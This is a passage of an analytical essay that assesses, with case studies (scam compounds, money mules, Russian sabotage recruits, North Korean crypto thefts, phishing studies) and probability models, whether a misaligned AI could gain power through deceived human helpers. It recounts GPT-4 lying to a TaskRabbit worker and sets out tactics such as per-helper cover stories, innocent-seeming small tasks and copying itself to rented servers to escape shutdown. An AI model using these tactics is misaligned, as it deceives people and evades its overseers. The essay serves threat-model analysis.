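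Myanmar is a similar case. In Kokang, a region on the Chinese border, the families behind many compounds also commanded the local militia and held public office, far more power than bribery could have bought. They gained this power before the online frauds, by siding with Myanmar's army when it took over the region in 2009. In late 2023 China issued warrants for the families' leaders and a rebel army attacked. Within about three months the families had lost the territory and several of them were in Chinese custody. Governments have found it harder to close the compounds around Myawaddy, near the Thai border, which have operated on land that other militias control.

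The sceptic seems closer to the truth about lasting control. Fraud can buy the tolerance of officials in a weak or corrupt state, but that tolerance hasn't survived determined pressure from a much stronger state. But states have mostly ended particular businesses rather than the fraud itself, so the claim that they can end it whenever they choose isn't quite right. In 2025, when governments were already raiding compounds, the FBI received 48% more complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud than the year before, and losses rose by 25%. The 2026 figures will be a better test, since Chen's arrest and many of the closures in Cambodia came too late to affect those for 2025.

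AI could make the raids less effective. Police can find a compound because hundreds of people have to eat and sleep there, and some of them escape and talk. A fraud run by AI agents would need a few rented servers and a much smaller staff, so it would have less to hide and fewer officials to bribe. It would still have to turn its victims' payments into spendable money, usually through accounts in other people's names. Anyone who gets hold of the keys to its cryptocurrency could also take it, and whoever owned those 127,271 bitcoin in 2020 lost them this way.

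## Whether helpers can be kept from knowing the plan

Fraudsters who need bank accounts in other people's names can often get them by advertising a job. The recruit receives payments from supposed customers, keeps a commission and sends the rest abroad. The recruit is a money mule, someone who moves stolen money through their own account, knowingly or not. A mule who thinks the job is real is also an unwitting accomplice, someone who carries out part of a plan without knowing the plan.

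Dividing a plan into small jobs reduces the persuasion it needs. Hardly anyone would agree to help rob a pensioner, but many people would forward a payment in return for $200. Because each helper is asked only to do a small, paid and plausible task, the compliance rate for each task can be high even if nobody would agree to the whole plan, and any limit on how persuasive an AI can be hardly matters.

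Lee objected that workers in the takeover stories would guess what they were making. Whether he is right depends on how much each task reveals about the plan and on what helpers do once they have guessed.

### Money mules

Recruiters for money mule schemes look for students, newcomers to a country, and people who are out of work or short of money, according to *81 arrested across Europe in money mule schemes*, an early report from OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. The recruiters approach people directly, on social media, or through job advertisements that look legitimate.

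Europol, the European Union's police agency, supports regular international operations against money mules, in which the European Banking Federation takes part. The totals below come from the Federation (2021), its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, and OCCRP's *Thousands Arrested in Global Crackdown on Money Mules* (2022).

| Operation | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
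|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

Investigators found between 23 and 57 mules for every recruiter. One recruiter can apparently manage dozens of people, though recruiters may also be harder to find than mules. The number of arrests was about a tenth of the number of mules identified in 2021 and 2023, and more than a quarter in 2022. A mule's chance of arrest is probably lower, because the police must have missed many mules.

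These totals don't show how many mules knew what they were doing. Asking them wouldn't settle it, since those who knew have a reason to deny it. Many probably suspect something and prefer not to ask. They may suit a fraudster better than innocent mules, who might mention the job to someone at the bank.

Mules matter more to bank theft than one might expect, because they can end up bearing the loss. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from an American rule that customers get their money back when somebody steals their bank password. Suppose a thief uses a stolen password to send $3,000 to a mule, who keeps $300 and irreversibly wires $2,700 abroad. When the account holder complains, the bank takes back the $3,000, leaving the mule $2,700 poorer.

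A mule who has lost $2,700 is unlikely to do it again. If each mule can be used only once, a thief with a million passwords and a hundred mules can carry out about a hundred thefts. *Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, therefore calls the recruitment of mules "the true bottleneck in online fraud". This partly supports the few-people argument, because a few compliant people are worth more than a huge number of passwords. But it also shows that compliant people can be scarce, and that a helper who learns the truth by losing money has to be replaced.

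Payments have changed since then. Instant transfers let a mule pass money on before the victim notices, but they still require an account in somebody's name. Cryptocurrency is a bigger change, because a victim of investment fraud who buys bitcoin and sends it to the fraudster makes the irreversible payment himself, which used to be the mule's job. The fraudster may still need a mule to turn the bitcoin into ordinary money. An AI might need to convert cryptocurrency less often than a criminal does, since some companies that rent out servers accept it.

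### A killing disguised as a prank

Forwarding money looks harmless, but the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, suggests that organisers can sometimes disguise even a murder from the people who carry it out. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards.

The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they believed they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show. They said men had already paid them to play similar tricks on other strangers. The Malaysian police thought the women knew the liquid was poisonous, partly because they hurried to wash their hands. No court decided who was right, because in 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah, and Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Huong went home within weeks.

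If the women were telling the truth, the rehearsals were the main reason they went along. By the day of the killing, they had already agreed to the same request several times, with no bad results. Someone who could never have persuaded them to commit murder only had to persuade them to play a prank.

However, talk alone was not enough, because the organisers also needed a nerve agent, which very few people can make, and men on the spot to direct the women. Four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia the same day, while the police caught both women within days. An AI without a body would have had to find other people to do what those four men did, and it would have been much harder to hide the plan from them than from the women.

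### Saboteurs recruited online

Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have accused Russia's intelligence services of hiring strangers online to burn, vandalise and photograph things. Russia denies it. The best-documented case is a fire at an east London warehouse in March 2024, which caused about £1.3 million in damage. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe how the recruitment worked.

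Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in Leicester, contacted the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation tied to the Russian state, on Telegram. He offered Jake Reeves, an online contact in Croydon, the job of setting fire to a warehouse. Reeves recruited a friend, Nii Mensah, who brought in two more men. Prosecutors accepted that only Earl knew at the time that the warehouse held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The other four knew they were helping to start a fire, but not why anyone wanted it.

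The plan had only one fully informed helper in Britain. But hiding the purpose from the others only slightly reduced the persuasion needed, because some tasks can't be made to look innocent, and these helpers still had to agree to commit arson at night beside a block of flats.

Learning the purpose also didn't put everyone off, so for some helpers secrecy matters less than money. Reeves found out who was behind the fire, boasted about it to a friend, and recruited Mensah again for an attack in Mayfair. Ashton Evans, who had come to Earl to buy cocaine, learned about the whole enterprise and offered to help instead of reporting it.

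But the police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire and Reeves and Mensah within the next nine days, before anyone had carried out the Mayfair plot. No Russian was ever at risk of arrest. Wagner had apparently refused to pay the full fee because the arson was so clumsy. The BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* reports that Earl got 17 years in prison. The judge also ruled that the crime's terrorist connection could count against men who hadn't known about it.

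*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the counter-terrorism research institute ICCT, covers 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators across Europe. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and almost all wanted money. Recruiters often began with a simple task for very little pay, then offered more money for more serious tasks. Many of the youngest recruits didn't know who the client was.

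Handlers also give helpers false reasons for the task. When one hired arsonist failed, the handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. A false reason can work better than none because the persuader can choose one that each helper already finds attractive.

The success rate is harder to establish. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) describes an earlier version of the same dataset, with 89 attacks carried out and 21 foiled. That would be a success rate of 81%, but intelligence services don't announce every plot they stop. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. If both accounts are right, more than 89 plots must have been foiled, over four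 times the number on record.

Arrest rates are also unclear, because lists of perpetrators include only people who were identified. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT says the authorities there rarely identify who was responsible. Some of the attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia. In Estonia, two men set fire to a Ukrainian restaurant and fled through three countries before police caught them in Italy, according to an Associated Press report in Insurance Journal (2025).

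According to the same report, most of the known sabotage did minimal damage, though investigating it takes up a lot of police time. Such sabotage suits a government that wants to annoy and exhaust its opponents, but it would be less useful to an AI that needed a particular job done well.

Russia seems to have wanted better helpers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026) reports that Poland's security service saw a shift in 2024 and 2025 towards recruiting organised criminals and people with military or police experience. Schuurman's *Russia's low-level agents* (2026) studied 145 such agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations, so the popular picture of agents whom Russia uses once and discards is not quite right. The article describes networks divided so that people at the bottom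 know little, but adds that careless Russian officers have made it harder for Moscow to deny involvement.

Russia's decision to train professionals is moderate evidence against running a serious plan through strangers who don't know what it is. If such strangers had worked well enough, Russia would have had less reason to train professionals, who cost more and know more. The police may also have got better at catching amateurs, which would make such a plan harder to carry out.

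### AI agents as employers

In an early example of an AI hiring a person, OpenAI's GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, during a 2023 test and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher carried out the model's actions on the web, so the test was better evidence that the model could invent a cover story than that it could carry out the task by itself.

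RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can search for people, post tasks and pay for them, opened in February 2026. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page doesn't show how many tasks have been completed. Signing up is much easier than finding work. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a reporter's attempt to find work there, which earned him nothing.

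Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings two weeks after the launch. They offered 12,049 places and attracted tens of thousands of applications, but whoever posted them had filled only 0.8% or 2.4% of the places, depending on which of the paper's totals is right. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software. Humans can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the listings, and heise online's *Rent a human* suspects that some of the sillier tasks were posted to feed the hype.

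Little had changed by 31 May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 genuine tasks, 404 of which had already been withdrawn. Only 72 carried a label linking them to an agent or bot, and those came from 20 names. One rival site had a single listing and another had none.

The company does some real business. Its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions collecting data for robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the agents usually work for a company or developer. So the service has had far more publicity than use, and its use is mostly people hiring other people through software.

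There are more people willing to do these jobs than there are jobs, so an AI with money could apparently get plenty of applicants for a small errand just by offering a fee. It wouldn't have to admit to being an AI, either. In February the website labelled every listing that came through the software channels as human, so applicants had no reliable way to tell whether an AI had posted it.

Some of the early tasks would fit easily into a larger plan. One account named "Claude" requested photographs of a glacier with the location recorded, and an automated service paid people to phone a public library and report what they learned. Nothing suggests that either task was part of a harmful plan, but a worker could not have known if it were. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules for spotting abusive listings, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. Such rules catch requests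 that look bad by themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters must also judge combinations of harmless-looking steps, which would be much harder if an AI spread the steps across several websites.

An employer who can't visit also needs proof that the work is done. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the tasks asked for a photograph and 31% for something that identified the worker. In London, Mensah filmed the fire and streamed it live to Earl. This proof protects the employer from cheats, but it also leaves evidence for the police.

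### Ten tasks and fifty helpers

Suppose a plan has ten tasks, each assigned to one helper who has a 50% chance of doing the job properly. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If five people are hired for each task instead, the chance that at least one of them succeeds at a given task is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, and the chance that all ten tasks get done is 0.97^10, or about 73%.

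But more helpers also means more people who might give the plan away. If each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does rises from 18% with ten helpers to 64% with fifty. With k helpers for each task, the chance of finishing without exposure is

(1 − 0.5^k)^10 × 0.98^(10k)

| Helpers per task | Helpers in all | All tasks done | Somebody exposes the plan | Done without exposure |
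|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| 3 | 30 | 26% | 45% | 14% |
| 5 | 50 | 73% | 64% | 27% |
| 10 | 100 | 99% | 87% | 13% |

Five helpers per task is the best choice here, but the plan still fails or is discovered almost three-quarters of the time. Hiring more than five makes failure or discovery more likely.

The planner would do better to hire one person for each task and look for a replacement only if that person fails. On each attempt there is a 49% chance that the helper succeeds quietly and a 49% chance that he fails quietly, in which case the planner tries again. The chance of eventually getting a task done without exposure is 0.49 / (1 − 0.49), or 96%, and for all ten tasks it is about 67%. This takes about twenty helpers instead of fifty, but it takes longer and doesn't work for a task that allows only one attempt, such as the attack at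 Kuala Lumpur airport.

Keeping helpers ignorant has an effect of similar size. If it cut each helper's chance of exposing the plan from 2% to 0.2%, fifty helpers would expose it 10% of the time, and the plan would have a 66% chance of succeeding without being exposed. The 2% is invented, and research on how conspiracies leak would give a better estimate. Long tasks are probably riskier than short ones because helpers have more time to wonder about their purpose. People who host laptops for North Korean workers, for instance, have months to wonder what the laptops are for.

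All these figures assume that helpers succeed, fail and talk independently, which they often won't. Five people who receive the same faulty instructions will probably all fail, so hiring five is hardly better than hiring one. If helpers know each other, leaks will tend to happen together. That makes it more likely that nobody talks, but any leak may reveal several tasks at once. ICCT found that about 90% of the saboteurs had acted with at least one other person.

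The calculation also treats any exposure as the end of the plan. But an unwitting helper who goes to the police can describe only one odd job, and an officer who hears that a stranger is paying for photographs of a glacier may reasonably do nothing.

### What changes if an AI is in charge

An AI can't go to prison, but this would give it little advantage over a hostile state, since the organisers of the London fire were also, in practice, beyond the reach of the police. It might gain more by doing without a middleman like Earl, who knew the purpose, recruited the next person and then got caught. The AI could brief each helper separately with a different cover story, so no human would need to know how the tasks fitted together.

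An AI that avoided middlemen would have to find every helper among strangers and pay them enough to make up for the lack of trust. Reeves and Mensah, by contrast, could recruit people who already knew and trusted them, and ICCT says friends played a crucial part in recruiting the younger saboteurs.

The AI's other weakness is that it does everything in writing. Earl told Evans to delete messages, Evans got rid of his phone after Earl's arrest, and much of their conversation was never recovered. An AI could also delete its own copies, but the hiring website, the payment company and the helpers may keep theirs, and investigators could look for one payer behind many small jobs. If the AI runs on its developer's computers, the developer may also have a record of it working out the plan. Police almost never get such a record from a human organiser. The record is useful only if someone reads it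 in time, and the developer wouldn't have one from an AI that had copied itself to rented servers.

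## How North Korea funds itself by deception

North Korea is poor, and sanctions cut it off from most of the world's banks. Its government still raises billions of dollars abroad by deceiving people over the internet, which makes it the closest real case to the AI in the few-people argument. Its two main methods are stealing cryptocurrency through hacking and having its programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names.

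### One developer's laptop

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the coins in a wallet that released them only after several staff members approved the transfer. The hackers started with Safe, the company that supplied the wallet's software.

On 4 February a developer at Safe downloaded what looked like a program for simulating stock investments, probably because somebody had persuaded them to. The developer was one of very few people at Safe with higher-level access, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The program gave the hackers control of the laptop, and they copied the temporary credentials that let the developer stay logged in without repeating the second login check.

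The hackers then altered the page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers and changed the destination address, according to CryptoRank. The staff approved what seemed to be a routine payment. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that they realised something was wrong only after the money had gone.

The deception at Bybit worked without anyone there having to trust a stranger. Requiring several approvals usually limits the harm one deceived person can do, but it did little here because all the approvers relied on the same false page. They needed a separate way to see where the money was going.

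How the hack began is less certain than how it ended. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* notes that Safe's account was preliminary and that the hackers had deleted their malware and the laptop's command history. The claim that somebody deceived the developer is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, and nobody has published the conversation.

### Two engineers at Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about four times as much from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, the company's investigation traced the attack to June, when an engineer installed a malicious program after clicking on an internet advertisement for a tampered version of Homebrew, a popular software package. Binance noticed and replaced the laptop, but the hackers had already learned what the engineer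 did and who else looked after the company's wallets.

*North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* (Roberts, 2026) describes how someone posing as a project director then contacted a second engineer, whose profile on a job-hunting site mentioned Binance. The engineer interviewed with a supposed HR representative and then with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. During the second interview, he was told to download an assignment that contained malicious code.

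Any job applicant expects interviews and a test, so the engineer's main mistake was opening the assignment on a device with access to his employer's systems. By 20 October the hackers were moving from his device to two others, and nine days later they had reached the tools that control the wallets.

As at Twitter, the first person the hackers deceived was useful mainly for information about whom to deceive next. The hackers could also seek out people with a high useful-position share, q, because engineers advertise their employers when they look for work. Binance forbids staff in similar roles to have LinkedIn profiles, presumably for that reason.

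Binance reports that it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. That is about 97% of 59 attempts, but it still failed to stop two. To have even a 50% chance of stopping all of 60 independent attempts, a company needs a nearly 99% chance of stopping each one.

The hackers also target people outside the big exchanges. According to the Justice Department (2026), a scheme called FaceStealer took more than $400 million in 18 months by exploiting victims' trust in video-call software and in people they knew. The department calls the scheme "Super Intelligence-Enabled", apparently meaning that the hackers used AI.

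### The totals, and how anyone knows

*North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counts 100 thefts since 2017. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) gives the US government's total for 2025. The first row of this table is approximate because it is calculated by subtracting the other two rows from TRM's figure.

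| Period | Stolen | Largest theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 | Roughly $3.4 billion | Ronin, 2022 |
| 2025 | More than $2 billion | Bybit, about $1.5 billion |
| January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion | Binance, about $6.4 billion |

A few thefts account for most of these totals, just as a few victims account for most of the money lost to romance fraud. Five thefts brought in $9.1 billion, and the other 95 averaged about $39 million. Without the Binance theft, the hackers would have taken only about $1 billion in 2026, half as much as the year before. An AI that relied on such thefts would need savings or another income to get through years when it stole little.

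The FBI has blamed the Bybit and Binance attacks on a group it calls TraderTraitor, which the Wilson Center places inside North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. Newspapers often use the name "Lazarus Group", which covers several of that service's teams. To attribute an attack, investigators compare its code and web addresses with those from earlier attacks and trace where the money goes. At Bybit, the malicious program contacted a web address almost identical to one that a security company had already tied to North Korea.

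That clue would be weak alone, since another group could imitate it. Attribution is more convincing when the code, the targets and the laundering all implicate the same group, and governments may also have intelligence that outsiders can't check. The FBI's alert on Binance, quoted by Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, says without qualification that North Korea "was responsible". On the day the alert came out, President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Lee (2026) in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*. North Korea denies responsibility, and Kim Yo Jong, its leader's sister, called the accusation "absurd".

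Some of the smaller attributions deserve more doubt. *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Bitget lost $352 million in September 2026 and that its head blamed North Korea by the next day. A company may find it less embarrassing to lose money to a hostile state than to an amateur hacker. But if Bitget is wrong, TRM's total falls by less than 3%. Bybit and Binance make up about 61% of the total, so it is roughly right as long as the FBI is right about those two.

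### Remote jobs under stolen names

The programmers' scheme requires more people and earns much less per victim. A worker, often based in China, applies for a remote job with a stolen or invented American identity. The employer sends a laptop to the worker's supposed home. A host who lives there turns it on and installs software that lets the worker use it from abroad while appearing to be in the United States. The host may also pass on the wages. Investigators call a house full of these computers a laptop farm.

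In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in Ohio, two of them American. Between 2019 and July 2025 their scheme allegedly placed workers with more than 70 employers and brought in about $3 million. The FBI went to more than 40 homes in Texas that September and seized about 187 devices. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who went to prison in 2025, ran a much larger laptop farm. She took the work from a stranger who contacted her on LinkedIn.

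As with money mules, little of this takes much persuasion. The employer pays an ordinary wage for programming and often gets the work it paid for, and the host looks after some computers for money.

The Ohio scheme ran for about six years, which suggests that some paid helpers will stay quiet for a long time even when they have many chances to wonder what the laptops are for. Prosecutors evidently think the two Americans knew they were taking part in a fraud, but the department notes that such schemes also use people who don't know.

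American agencies published their first joint warning about these workers in May 2022 and have issued several more since. As employers have become better at spotting them, the workers have responded by hiring Americans for more kinds of tasks and sometimes subcontracting a whole job to someone in a third country. This keeps the money coming but adds people who expect a share and could report the scheme.

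Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some North Korean workers who could barely program or write professional English were using Claude to pass interviews and then to do the work. Claude was already supplying much of the skill in those jobs, while people supplied a face, an identity and a bank account. An AI working for itself would still need those things, and it would need someone to host the laptop if an employer insisted on sending one. The Ohio and Texas cases suggest that it could find hosts, though the FBI might catch them.

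### How many people stand behind the money

Officials estimate that these workers together earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A theft involves a very different number of deceived people than the jobs do.

| Case | Takings | Deceived | Deceived for each $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Two engineers | 0.03 |
| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | One developer, and the staff who approved the transfer | Fewer than one |
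| Ohio scheme, 2019 to 2025 | About $3 million | More than 70 employers | About 2,300 |

At the Ohio scheme's rate, earning $100 million would also take about 470 people like those charged, including 67 American helpers. The real number is probably higher, because prosecutors rarely charge everyone involved.

In the thefts, the deceivers greatly outnumber the people they deceive. Lee reports that North Korea selects students who are good at mathematics and science and trains them in hacking for three to five years. Nobody outside the country knows exactly how many people work on the thefts. If it were 5,000, including those who move the money, there would have been about 250 of them for each $100 million stolen in 2025 and about 70 in 2026. The table leaves out their many failed attempts.

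This favours the argument that a few people would be enough. Copies of an AI could do most of the 5,000's work, which is research, programming, messages and interviews. An AI could not itself be the engineer who opens the file, but that role took only two people.

### What the state got for it

According to Lee, the Binance theft was equivalent to 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025, which puts the economy at about $29 billion. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of the stolen money, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That leaves the hackers with at most about $3.4 billion, or 12% of the economy. The money may matter even more than that percentage suggests, because the government can hardly earn foreign currency honestly.

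North Korea uses cryptocurrency to trade in raw materials and weapons, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025), which summarises a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. According to Newsday, the report also found that officials had organised the thefts and false jobs to pay for nuclear weapons research. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of the subject. But the team's members, listed in its 2025 statement, are the United States and ten partner governments.

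Nobody can match a particular missile to a particular theft, because money from one source frees up money from another. North Korea also publishes no usable figure for its weapons spending, so the share that the thefts pay for is unknown. If its military took a quarter of the economy, or about $7 billion a year, the money still missing from Binance would cover about half a year of military spending. The quarter is only a guess, but the thefts are clearly large enough to matter to a weapons programme.

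North Korea is arguably the best example for people who think a few compliant people are enough. It raised money without winning anyone over to its cause, even though it was already under heavy sanctions and its targets had received years of warnings. Michael O'Loughlin, a board member of Blockchain Ireland, told Lee in an interview that "sometimes you only need to compromise one person with the right access."

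The money may also have helped Kim Jong-un resist pressure from the United States. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, thinks that the thefts, together with better relations with Russia and China, leave Kim with less reason to compromise over nuclear weapons. Being able to refuse American demands is a kind of lasting control that the owners of scam compounds never had.

However, the thefts helped to maintain power that already existed. Kim's family had ruled the country for decades before anyone invented cryptocurrency, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The thefts have not given North Korea control over any other country, or over the companies it robbed. Binance, for example, reopened withdrawals after about 48 hours and replaced 98% of the stolen coins within a week.

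North Korea has earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, far more than the $12.8 billion its hackers have stolen since 2017. It earned that money because it had soldiers and ammunition to offer, which it could not have gotten through deception.

### The advantages of being a state

North Korea's greatest advantage over an ordinary criminal is that being caught does it very little harm. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft, and twenty months later, the FBI says, the same group robbed Binance. The United States can charge the hackers but can't arrest them while they stay in North Korea or another country that won't hand them over. More sanctions would make little difference because the country is already under so many.

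An AI would have no such protection. If investigators linked a theft to it, they would look for the computers it was running on, and the companies that owned those computers would probably switch it off. It might survive by keeping copies in several countries, but unlike North Korea, it would always have to hide where it was.

Stolen money is harder for an AI to spend than for North Korea. Within days of the Binance theft, the hackers had used about 12,000 wallets and made about 40,000 transactions, moving money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. An AI could do this easily, and *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that security companies are already seeing new automated methods of laundering. But anyone who follows a payment to its end finds what it bought. Investigators who trace a North Korean fuel purchase learn that the country has some fuel,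 while those who trace an AI's server rental may learn where the AI is.

The freezing of the Binance money shows another limit. Much of it was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers keep the coins' value close to a dollar and can freeze individual holdings. TRM Labs reported on 30 October that stablecoin issuers and the council of one cryptocurrency network had frozen nearly $2.7 billion. The hackers still held $2.4 billion in coins with no issuer to freeze them. An AI would presumably learn to prefer those too, but it would still have to find somebody willing to accept them as payment for what it needed.

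North Korea can also wait three years to launder the money if it has to, because it still collects taxes and sells coal in the meantime. An AI with rent due on its servers might have to spend traceable coins quickly, but it would have no population to feed or army to pay. A few million dollars a year would keep a modest number of copies running, so an AI could survive on one of the smaller thefts. However, even the billions missing from Binance are much less than the largest computing projects cost.

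An AI might try to gain a state's protection by working for it. A government that spends years training its hackers would have good reason to shelter an AI that already had their skills, and wouldn't necessarily care where it came from. The AI would then have electricity, a secure building and an army to protect it from the FBI. But the government could also shut it down, and would have long experience of controlling people who are useful to it.

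## Whether failed attempts warn defenders in time

Binance stopped nearly every North Korean attempt against it in 2026, but the hackers still robbed it. People who think a few compliant people are enough often point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and sceptics can reply that noticing a single attempt is enough for a defender. Both arguments leave out timing. A warning may stop the attack if it arrives before anyone complies, but it mostly helps the police if it arrives after the money has gone.

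### A race between compliance and reporting

Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time. Each complies with probability p, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose also that a single report ends the plan. Let W be the chance that somebody complies before anybody reports. The first person complies with probability p. If the first person does nothing, which has probability 1 − p − r, the AI is back where it started. So

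W = p + (1 − p − r)W

which gives

W = p / (p + r)

If 2% of people comply and 10% report, W, the chance of reaching someone who complies before someone who reports, is one in six. A plan that needs three compliant people before the first report needs this to happen three times in a row, and the chance of that is one in 216.

The formula doesn't include N, the number of people approached. Asking more people doesn't make up for a tiny compliance rate here, as it normally would, because everyone the AI asks might also report it. If p were one in a million and r were still 10%, W would be about one in 100,000, even if the AI could write to everybody on Earth.

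The result depends heavily on what the AI asks people to do. Staff may report a strange email, but hardly anyone reports an advertisement for a courier job. If 5% of people accept such a job and one in a thousand reports it, the AI has a 98% chance of hiring somebody before the first report, and a 94% chance of hiring three people. An AI that asks for small, innocent-looking tasks is therefore likely to find help before defenders are warned, but defenders are likely to be warned first if the request is openly criminal.

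An attacker can also improve the odds by approaching people one at a time and stopping when someone accepts. If 2% of employees would accept a bribe and 10% would report the offer, hackers who offer bribes to 50 employees will almost certainly be reported. If they instead stop at the first acceptance, they have about a one in six chance of getting it before anyone reports them.

### What one report can stop

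A report usually protects only the company that receives it, and the AI can try another. If the AI has a one-in-six chance at each company of winning somebody over before anyone reports it, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at one or more of 20 companies. If it needs to win over three people at the same company before a report, with the same odds for each person, it has to try about 150 companies for an even chance of success.

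Defenders do much better if they share reports and can tell that the attempts come from the same source. They do best if someone works out that a misaligned AI is responsible and its developer shuts it down, which would stop all the attempts at once unless the AI had copied itself elsewhere.

Some attackers buy access from a criminal who has already broken in. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), brokers who sell access to other people's networks typically ask about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. If an AI bought one, the broker would have made the failed attempts, and any warnings from them would point to the broker.

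### Fifteen months of fake emails

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) provides some of the best evidence on how often people report suspicious emails. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, worked with a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent each of 14,733 employees eight fake phishing emails at random times. It also added a button to their email program for reporting anything suspicious.

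The employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails, and 32% of the employees clicked at least once. About a quarter went further at least once, for example by typing a password into the fake page. Randomly chosen employees saw a warning above each fake email and clicked about a third as often as those who saw none. A longer warning that explained what was suspicious worked no better than a short one.

The company also randomly chose half the employees to see a training page whenever they fell for an email. These employees clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, against 647. A specialist firm had designed the page according to the usual advice. Lain and colleagues suggest that it gave people a false sense of security, since 43% of those who remembered it in a later questionnaire said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 people completed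 the questionnaire. Nobody had to read the page, so compulsory training might work better. The San Diego trial found a small benefit, so this kind of training probably does little either way.

Reporting went better: employees reported 9.4% of the fake emails and didn't tire of it over the 15 months. Those who heard they had been right to report an email went on to report more. Office workers reported 22% of the fake emails they received, while staff who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop workers, reported 7.6%.

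About 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Software filtered out most of the incorrect reports, so the IT department had to judge only about one and a half emails a day. In the last five months, employees' reports also led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling nearly 29,000 emails.

More recent figures come from Verizon's 2025 report, as quoted by the security company DomainTools (2025). About 21% of recently trained users reported phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%, but training hardly changed how often people clicked. Verizon's median click rate a year later was 1.4%. The table applies the formula to both sets of figures.

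| Case | p | r | One complies before any report | Three comply before any report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 10% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Lain and colleagues, all emails | 4.1% | 9.4% | 31% | 3% |
| Lain and colleagues, emails without a warning | 7.6% | 9.4%, assumed | 45% | 9% |
| Verizon, base rate | 1.4% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| Verizon, recently trained | 1.4% | 21% | 6% | 0.02% |

For Lain and colleagues, p is the share of emails that led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password. For Verizon, p is only the share of people who clicked, so the Verizon rows overstate the attacker's chances. Those rows also combine figures from different years, and people with recent training may differ from others in other ways. Still, training that hardly affects clicking could be worth paying for if it makes people four times as likely to report the email.

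### Reports that come too late

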